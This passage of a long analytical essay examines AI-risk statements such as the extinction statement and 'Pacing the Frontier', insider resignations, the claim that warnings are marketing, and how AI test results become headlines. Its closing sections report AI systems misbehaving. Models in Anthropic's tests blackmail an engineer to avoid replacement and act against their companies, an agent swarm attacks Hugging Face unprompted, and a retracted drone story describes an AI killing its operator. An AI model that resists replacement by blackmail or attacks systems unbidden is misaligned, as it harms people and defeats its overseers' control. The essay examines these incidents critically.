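| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 30 words | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly approves | More than 800 public figures at first, later tens of thousands of people | A growing petition, but no ban |
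| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | About 150 words | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development | 1,134 employees on launch day, 267 of them anonymous | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic |

The totals in the table are not comparable. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or in person, while the pause letter's page has a form for adding a name and gives a contact address for people who were listed by mistake. For the superintelligence statement, Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* counted public figures, and The Daily Beast counted more than 2,000 people. A later newsletter from the Center for AI Safety gave over 50,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and another of the institute's pages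 shows 134,015. Different counting dates may explain the gap. Totals like these mainly measure how long and how widely somebody has campaigned.

### Twenty-two words

The one-sentence "Statement on AI Risk", published in May 2023, reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

"Mitigating" means reducing, so signers can support it whether they think the risk is 1 percent or 90 percent. The word also allows the head of an AI company to count the work of the company's safety team as mitigation and continue building AI. "From AI" is broad enough to cover misuse as well as misalignment.

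A "global priority" is one priority among others, and the sentence doesn't specify who should act, how much they should spend or what should be given less attention. "Alongside" can mean that AI belongs on the same list as nuclear war, or that it is just as dangerous. Like other comparisons with nuclear war and pandemics, this one suggests that governments should handle the problem, but it doesn't specify what they should do.

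The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI describes no mechanism and proposes no policy, so someone who wanted to halt AI development could sign it alongside someone who wanted to build AI first, but carefully. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, though none had signed the pause letter. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists executives from several companies as signatories and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

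The organisers were the first to add what the statement left out. The headline of their press release says that top AI scientists warn of an extinction risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which turns the statement's "alongside" into a claim about size. The release also refers to J. Robert Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb. In *The Guardian*, the headline of Abdul (2023), *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts*, stays close to the statement's wording but omits "mitigating", so it could be read as recommending extinction. The German broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) mentions executives instead of scientists. Both groups had signed, but the choice changes the story because executives sell the technology that scientists study.

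DW also noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The preamble explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion. The statement did well by that measure. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, which would have been hard to do with 600 words about watermarks and liability.

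### Why some Americans disagreed

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found in a survey that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. It later asked a new sample whether they agreed and had them explain why in their own words. In that sample, 31.2 percent disagreed. The researchers coded the explanations for recurring themes, and a single comment could contain several.

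| Theme among those who disagreed | Share |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection is to the comparison. Many comments said that AI did not belong with pandemics or nuclear war, and many others named climate change, which the sentence leaves out. People who argue this way may still want governments to reduce the risk from AI, but they declined to put it on a level with nuclear war, which the sentence asked them to do, or at least they read it that way. The word that helped the organisers gather signatures was therefore an obstacle for part of the audience.

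Younger people raised other priorities more often than older people (43.3 percent versus 27.8 percent). The researchers found this difference while exploring the data and wanted a larger sample to confirm it. The group was small and must have had between 300 and 370 people, because the two who remarked that AI has no physical body made up 0.6 percent of it.

Those who answered "not yet" often treated AI's present weakness as a reason not to worry now. They may have assumed, without saying so, that there would be time to react later. Some in the control group believed that an AI can only do what people program it to do, roughly what Douglas Hartree told BBC listeners in 1951. Few people dismissed the whole subject as science fiction, although advocates tend to expect that reaction.

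The study records people's stated reasons, which may not be their actual ones. Rethink Priorities points out that people often justify an opinion after forming it, and that someone whose objection is answered may find another. The organisation also didn't formally analyse the comments of those who agreed. So the figures don't show that removing the mention of nuclear war would have won over a third of the opponents, which would take a survey experiment to test.

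### A ban, and a request for tools

The superintelligence statement of 2025 again made a plain demand, but with two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that the development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Neither condition comes with a test, so people could sign whether they expected scientists to agree within five years or never. The organisers also distinguished superintelligence from ordinary AI products, so liking chatbots was no reason to refuse to sign. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its press release that AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing problems.

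The statement attracted an unusual mixture of people, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump, and much of the coverage focused on their names. Extinction appears only in the statement's paragraph of context, not in its demand, and comes last in a list that starts with people becoming economically obsolete. The Daily Beast nevertheless gave fear of extinction as the reason for the statement, and captioned its illustration with a warning that AI could trigger extinction.

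*Pacing the Frontier* asks for less than a pause. It warns that AI companies may soon automate AI research and that systems could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. It requests "technical and governance tools" so that the world could slow this down if it had to. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls the language careful and slightly vague. She quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and reported that "they don't want a pause".

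thezvi lists the choices that made this possible. The organisers separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, used "pacing" rather than "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out how bad the outcome could be. The comments of OpenAI employees who signed show how much room this left. Vie McCoy wrote that she was not in favour of stopping. Leo Gao wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll wanted the world to be able to agree on a slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

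Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, went through the text clause by clause and thought it too soft. He objected to the opening claim that AI could help create a dramatically better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed". He wrote that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing would close it rather than start by praising the commute. He suspected that "emerging risks" was meant to suggest today's security problems to the public and the end of humanity to the signatories. thezvi agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but defends it as necessary to get the signatures. Soares did praise the passage about systems moving beyond human control.

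Some coverage confused a request for the ability to slow AI down with a request to slow it down. A CNN report that appeared as ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) opens by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI down, and gives the actual request in the next paragraph. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile article in the Stanford student newspaper The Stanford Review, also describes the signatories as calling on the government to "slow down" the frontier, when they had asked for tools to pace it. The organisers are partly responsible for the confusion, because nobody needs an international effort to speed AI up, so readers will take "pace" to mean "slow".

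The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* described the request correctly and collected early objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop." The statement's answer to Sinofsky is that each company faces strong pressure not to slow down alone. Its answer to Catalini is weaker, because the international tools it asks for do not yet exist.

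The letter's effects are hard to separate from those of the OpenAI break-in. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to the letter, though both were reportedly also working on more powerful models. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman instead says that the break-in forced OpenAI to pause training. Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, connected the letter to his bill for an AI "kill switch", but he had introduced it five days before the letter came out. The letter gave people who already wanted to act something to cite, and Amodei used its central word in the title of an essay that September.

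### What a signature proves

Critics argue that signatures on such statements are not evidence about AI, and much of this criticism is right. People who sign are a selected group. thezvi quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, or roughly 4 percent overall. The other 96 percent may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or not yet heard of the statement. If a company has 10,000 employees and 300 sign, the number who agree could be 300 or 6,000.

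Not all of the signers are experts. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta in a copy of the launch-day list. They include chief scientists and leading alignment researchers, but also a recruiter, a sales executive and a content producer. The organisers accurately called them employees, so a reader who takes them all for scientists is misreading the description.

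Prestige can mislead in a similar way. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and knows a great deal about how training works, but that doesn't make him an authority on whether governments could enforce a ban. The one-sentence 2023 statement gives no reasons, so readers can't check whether his reasons for signing are good. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* left a public comment.

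A series of statements shows less additional support than it seems to, because some people sign more than one. Amodei, Dawn Song, Anca Dragan, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever signed both the one-sentence statement of 2023 and the statement of 2026. Song and Dragan were listed as professors at Berkeley in 2023, but by 2026 they held senior posts at Meta and Google, and the press counted them among the insiders.

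Defenders reply that the signatures were meant to create "common knowledge", not to prove the risk. The organisers of the 2023 and 2025 statements both described their aim in those words, and Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another company, used the same phrase when he signed in 2026. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If half the researchers at a company are worried but each believes that the others are not, they may all keep quiet, and their silence reinforces that belief. A public list breaks this pattern because the worried researchers see the names and know that their colleagues have seen them too.

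Even a small and selected list of signatories can disprove the claim that only outsiders worry about AI, provided it includes a few prominent insiders. The heads of three leading AI companies and two of the world's most cited computer scientists disproved it in 2023, when they signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. But such a list can't show that most AI researchers are worried. That requires a survey that also reaches the people who would never sign.

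It also matters who held the false belief. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", revised his published probabilities on the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared and became more hopeful that people would choose wisely. Although he follows the companies closely, he still learned something from the names. Members of the public may need something other than a longer list of names. Rethink Priorities found that people who disagreed with the 2023 sentence mainly thought that other problems were more urgent or that AI would not kill everyone, and more names would not answer either objection. Doubt that experts are worried was not among the main themes.

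## Warnings by insiders and the question of motive

Someone who quits a job over AI risk and explains why doesn't have hundreds of co-signers to share the blame if they are wrong, and the audience judges the person along with the claim. Psychologists who study persuasion divide that judgement into expertise, which is whether the speaker is in a position to know the truth, and trustworthiness, which is whether the speaker would report it honestly. Employees of AI companies have seen systems and heard conversations that outsiders haven't, which adds to their expertise. Many also own shares in their employer, so listeners may wonder what they stand to gain.

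A warning is harder to dismiss when the speaker sacrifices something to give it, because a person who only wanted money or attention would be less willing to do so. The insiders who have spoken up since 2023 have made very different sacrifices.

### Hinton and the "godfather" label

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he had thought general AI, which would match people across most intellectual work, was decades away, but now expected it sooner. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton puts the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent.

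Reporters introduced Hinton as the "godfather of AI", a nickname that establishes his expertise and frames the news as the story of an inventor who regrets his invention. But the press also uses it for Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him. LeCun has dismissed such fears for years, so readers who defer to the "godfathers" will find that they disagree.

Hinton was 75 and near the end of his career, so he probably gave up less by leaving Google than a younger researcher would have. But leaving freed him from the suspicion that Google was shaping his words. Some readers took his exit as an accusation against the company, but he wrote on Twitter that he thought it had acted responsibly.

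Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling superintelligence, left the company in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that "the world is in peril", which appeared on the screens of about a million people.

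### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes most of his seven posts. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." and that this was not a marketing stunt. He also said that executives tone down their language for the press and admit to more fear in private.

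Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he urged researchers still at the companies to call for different conditions.

He was well placed to report what his colleagues believe, the part of the warning that outsiders could least easily have supplied. He had less of an advantage in judging whether those beliefs are true. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race will eventually skip steps in its oversight. So when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he seems to have meant that entering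 the race at all is irresponsible, a judgement anyone can make or reject without inside knowledge.

The same interview revealed that Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months. Employees must stay six months before their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but a ban on more capable models would be unlikely to raise their price.

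PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) placed Coxon among many people, inside and outside the industry, who worry that the technology could escape human control. This told readers which danger he meant. NDTV let him speak at much greater length, but it opened by saying he had worked at Anthropic for three years, when he had been there for four months. This made him seem like a veteran of the company. Its headline also presented his report of what AI developers believe as a direct claim about what AI could do.

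Coxon's first post had over 115 million views within a day, according to Axios, and *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), gives a figure of 169 million by 13 September, about 28 times Leike's total. More senior people had given much the same warning before, so Lichtenberg attributes the reach to readers' existing grievance against the industry rather than to the argument. He notes that Americans had turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them quickly was not a good thing.

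Lichtenberg's other explanation is the "availability cascade", a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. This can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one. Coxon's much larger audience is therefore no reason to believe him over Sharma, who said something similar. That audience did get politicians to respond. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development.

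### Hubinger's ten percent

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon while keeping his job. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of that above 10 percent within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

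Coxon had written that AI "could" kill everyone, which is compatible with almost any probability above zero. Hubinger gave a specific probability, and he also made it difficult for Anthropic to describe Coxon as a junior employee who had misunderstood his colleagues. In a follow-up, he wrote that the risk from present models was low. He was concerned about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's "intelligence explosion".

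Hubinger's estimate spread further than the follow-up. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than", although her summary kept the point about current risks. paddo's summary applied the estimate to "this decade", but Hubinger had said the next decade, which runs to 2036, about six years after this one ends. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport went furthest, presenting an employee's fear as a company's threat in the title *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

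CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* made a subtler change by attaching the figure to the word "could". Taken literally, this means a 10 percent chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than a 10 percent chance that it will do so. Hubinger's two sentences allow either reading, though people who give such figures normally mean the chance that it will happen. Financial Express explained that the estimate was Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's, and that it concerned future systems.

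### Amodei's essay and the replies of his rivals

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of about 3,800 words. According to paddo, he had already said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

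He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, whatever its competitors did. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

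The essay gave reporters a policy to write about as well as a fear. The policy was much milder than what Coxon wanted. He had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. The two men largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether a careful company should keep building.

The example to which Amodei attached a date was a botnet, but many readers came across his essay as part of a story about extinction. The headline of Zee News' *It can take over the internet* also left out a condition, since Amodei was writing about a swarm more capable than any that existed. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the July attack as the misbehaviour of an agent in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face". Amodei's shorthand, "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", may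 have caused this mistake, because it doesn't make clear who attacked whom.

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay "the right path forward" but said the details needed work, and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body. The posts produced headlines about rivals uniting, although Outlook India observed that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Amodei had asked for relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman disagreed a day later, saying the companies needn't wait for an exemption or for legislation.

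### Trump's rejection

President Trump responded on Monday 14 September, posting that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and saying that the country had one. According to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026), he also claimed there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* quotes him as saying that Amodei was now pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

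None of these remarks addresses whether AI is improving itself or whether anyone could stop a swarm of agents. Trump questioned Amodei's character and recast the danger as losing to China. His vice president, JD Vance, questioned the motive more directly. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* quotes him as saying that he feels "a little bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it looks to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

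Democrats used the warnings against Trump. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, called the essay an admission that the country was driving a dark, winding road with its headlights off, and said the president had nodded off. With midterm elections due in November and many voters opposed to new data centres, a warning about future machines became part of a party dispute within a week. The White House and the leading companies still agreed on a voluntary accord at the end of September. Amodei later said it called for steps similar to his evaluators.

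### The marketing objection, premise by premise

Several critics suspected the industry of advertising itself. They emphasise different points, but the full argument goes roughly like this:

1. Warning that AI could kill everyone tells customers and investors that AI is extremely powerful.
2. The warning also invites rules that large companies can live with and small ones can't.
3. The people who give the warning own shares in those companies, or work for them.
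4. Therefore the public should treat the warning as advertising or lobbying.

Michael Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies spending such vast sums need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that can end human history. He jokes that AI capable of wiping out civilisation can surely answer some emails.

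The accusation that warnings are marketing fits some warnings better than others. A company that says its model is dangerously good at breaking into computers is describing a skill that people will pay for. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the accusation about security warnings in September, when he said that AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. A warning about misalignment is less useful as an advertisement, because a bank or a hospital would learn from it that the product may stop following instructions. Serazio himself studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports include empowerment and efficiency. If companies believed that fear of extinction sold software to the public, they would presumably use it in their advertisements.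 Investors may respond differently, since they could accept a small chance of disaster for a large chance of owning part of the most valuable company in the world.

The claim about rules is an accusation of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to restrain. Fixed costs are the simplest way this happens. If an annual safety audit cost $10 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay 0.02 percent of it, while one with $20 million would pay half. Limits on speed could also protect the leading companies, since whoever is ahead when everyone slows down is likely to stay ahead. Amodei gave critics some support for this argument when he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the request to relax competition rules "a cartel by any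 other name". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which saw a plan to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies".

Whether the rules would favour established companies depends on how they are written. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators would go to frontier companies, and a start-up far behind them would not have to pay for evaluators. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had asked for binding audits of frontier models in June, so it didn't invent the request to fit the mood in September. But a company hoping for favourable rules would have asked early too, so the timing is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive.

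People who agree about the danger of capture can draw opposite conclusions. Vance used it as a reason to be wary of regulation. David Sacks, an investor and frequent critic of Amodei, told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic" and said that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, uses the danger of capture as a reason to take the decision away from the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that even if Amodei is completely sincere, that is no reason to let his industry police itself. This argument is stronger than an accusation of bad faith because it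 does not depend on Amodei's motives.

The executives have money at stake. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, Musk's company had raised $20 billion, and Anthropic was renting computing capacity from Musk, who then announced that its chief executive was right. But these financial interests don't show that the warnings are false. A doctor who is paid to treat an illness profits from the diagnosis, and the patient may still be ill. The payment is a reason to get a second opinion, preferably from someone who won't profit from the treatment.

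In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) tries to avoid the question of belief by asking who benefits. She finds that the people who profit from AI are likely to profit from investment in AI safety as well. She is also suspicious of the timing, because the warnings came just as opposition to data centres was growing. Whatever the executives believe, she argues, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid addressing present harms. That claim is about the effect of the warnings on public attention, so evidence about anyone's motives can't confirm or refute it.

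### Warnings that fit the objection badly

AI companies may later have used the warning to look powerful to investors, but they could not have invented it for that purpose. Alan Turing gave it on the radio in 1951 and Norbert Wiener illustrated it with a bottle factory in 1960, when no AI company stood to gain from it. Stuart Russell has made the case as a university professor. Academics have interests of their own, including grants and book sales, but a professor whose grant depends on AI safety does not need AI companies to look powerful to investors.

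Some resignations are stronger evidence of a principled motive than others. Coxon gave up shares and, according to Zee News, left the AI industry. Leike joined Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Sutskever founded a new AI company. Both may have acted entirely on principle, but a sceptic can fairly say that leaving also helped their careers. Axios makes a similar point about people who left Google over safety after years of work, whose shares had presumably vested.

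Hubinger's post is also hard to reconcile with the objection. A marketing department might like the public to hear that its product is powerful, but it would hardly ask the head of alignment science to announce that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence. The stock market offers only weak evidence against the objection. Stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay because investors feared slower construction of data centres, and Lennard concedes that AI stocks had fallen. A successful advertisement would not have that effect, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed, and a fall in chip companies' share prices doesn't show what happened to the value of either company.

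Alberto mentions the possibility that Coxon's resignation was part of an orchestrated campaign, but considers it irrelevant to whether the worries are reasonable. Anyone who argues that there was such a campaign should say what evidence would count against it. The claim can't be tested if even a lost shareholding, an admission of failure and a fall in the market are interpreted as marketing.

### Honest and still mistaken

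The science writer Philip Ball believes Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but doesn't find this reassuring. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack, which anyone could have read about. Ball says Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air" and complains that no reporter appeared curious about how Hubinger got it. He notes that Hinton, whose Nobel Prize Sanders cited as a reason to listen, makes claims about AI and consciousness that dismay cognitive scientists.

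Ball has good reason to distinguish honesty from accuracy, since people can mislead others sincerely as well as deliberately. Insiders may overrate AI because people who expect little of the technology rarely spend their careers on it, and those who join the field spend their days with others who think as they do. The same explanation applies to hopeful predictions, and Ball is just as scornful of Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. Amodei's essay, which also contains warnings, opens with the prediction that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

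However, Ball doesn't show that insiders forecast worse than other people. Showing that would require a record of dated predictions by insiders and comparable outsiders, scored by the same rules. Some insiders have also been wrong in the other direction. When Hinton changed his mind in 2023, he admitted that he had expected slower progress. Until someone keeps such a record, it is more useful to ask what a particular insider is in a position to know. Hubinger's position gives him good information about whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, but much less of an advantage in estimating the chance that everyone will die by 2036.

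### Telling sincerity from marketing

Evidence helps distinguish a sincere warning from marketing only if a sincere speaker would be more likely to produce it than a marketer. Imagine 200 employees who warn about AI, of whom 100 are sincere and 100 want to raise the value of their shares. If 30 of the sincere employees would give up shares to deliver the warning, but only 3 of the others would, the odds are ten to one that someone who gave up shares is sincere. If all 200 would publish an essay, publishing one leaves the odds even. The same reasoning applies to each of the public gestures of autumn 2026.

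Coxon's loss of shares is some evidence of sincerity, although nobody has published their value. Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 may be weaker evidence. He told *Fortune* that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", but a month earlier OpenAI's finance chief had told employees that a listing could come as early as 2027 if business went well. If the company was not going to list in 2026 anyway, it gave up very little by announcing the decision.

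Private statements would be better evidence of motive. Someone using fear to sell should sound more frightened in public than at work, but Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers sound more frightened at work. Outsiders could check his claim if a court or legislative committee obtained internal messages. A company that lists its shares must also describe its risks to investors and can face lawsuits if it misleads them, so readers will be able to compare Anthropic's prospectus with Amodei's essays. The comparison will probably be of limited use, because lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

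A long record of concern about AI is slight evidence that a person's warnings are sincere. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so his concern predates his financial stake in the company. He may still have found it easier to act on that concern when doing so suited the business. In November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation and reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also claimed that the company had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi answers that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at its own expense and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice. An independent account of those decisions,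 including the ones where Anthropic put revenue first, would be better evidence than the company's own list. Polls on whether AI leaders believe their own warnings can measure the public's trust in those leaders but can't establish whether the warnings are sincere.

Serazio writes that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, and that it can be part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". This main point would hold even if the speaker were proven sincere, because a customer who hears that AI is powerful enough to end the world may be impressed regardless of the speaker's intent.

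Anthropic's strategy depends on a reputation for taking the danger seriously to bring in talent and business, so a sincere warning from the company is also supposed to help it sell. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which responsible conduct attracts employees, and sometimes customers and press attention, until competitors have to copy it. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. thezvi worries that applicants may praise such practices because they want the job, which would give competitors a false impression of how much the practices matter.

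## How tests and incidents become headlines

People who warn about misaligned AI can now point to tests in which AI systems misbehaved and, since July 2026, to a break-in at a real company, so they no longer have to rely on analogies and signed statements. Such evidence usually first appears in a technical document dozens of pages long. The company behind the document publishes a summary, reporters write stories from it, and an editor reduces each story to a headline of about ten words.

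To judge how worrying a result is, a reader needs to know whether the situation was real or invented, how often the system behaved that way, and what its operators had told it to do. These details are the easiest to cut because a sentence reporting the result still makes sense without them.

### A drone that never flew

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a drone whose AI earned points for finding and destroying enemy missile sites, but a human operator sometimes told it to hold back. The Irish Times' *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023) quotes him: "So what did it do? It killed the operator".

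The society's written summary of the talk, reproduced in Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, called this a "simulated test". The Irish Times kept "simulated" in its article but left it out of the headline, so someone who read only the headline could have thought a person had died. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* borrowed the name of the computer in the *Terminator* films and presented the story as a real test. PC Gamer's *A US Air Force AI drone simulation ended with the drone going rogue* was more careful and described the dead operator as simulated too.

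Even the careful version was wrong, because nobody had run the simulation. On 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke", according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. He had been describing a thought experiment. The society's summary left out this most important fact before any journalist saw it, so a newspaper that copied the summary word for word would still have misinformed its readers. A reporter could have caught the mistake by asking the Air Force which software it had tested, when, and how many times.

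The story is a good thought experiment. Like Wiener's bottle factory, it involves a score that leaves out something people care about, and it adds a reason to remove the person who can say no. People who knew the argument had been expecting a result like this, which may have made them less inclined to check it. The retraction means that the story is not evidence, but it doesn't count against the argument, since Hamilton's scenario is no more or less plausible than it was before he told it.

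### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic described one of its blackmail tests in Claude 4's system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. The testers gave the model, Claude Opus 4, access to emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. In these scenarios the model "often" threatened to reveal the affair. Willison quotes the passage in *Agentic Misalignment* and remarks that it unsurprisingly attracted a lot of media attention.

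Anthropic followed this with a study of 16 models from several developers. beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* reprints Anthropic's highlights. The researchers placed the models in hypothetical companies, gave them only harmless business goals, and let them read sensitive information and send emails without asking anyone. They then confronted the models with either a plan to replace them or a change in the company's direction that conflicted with their goal. In at least some cases, models from every developer acted against their company when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal.

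The researchers had designed the test so that there was no other way. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) points out that they acknowledge this in the study's supplementary materials, along with the strong pressure the scenario put on the model. Anthropic's highlights mention the condition, but a reader could easily think "the only way" describes a situation the model happened to be in.

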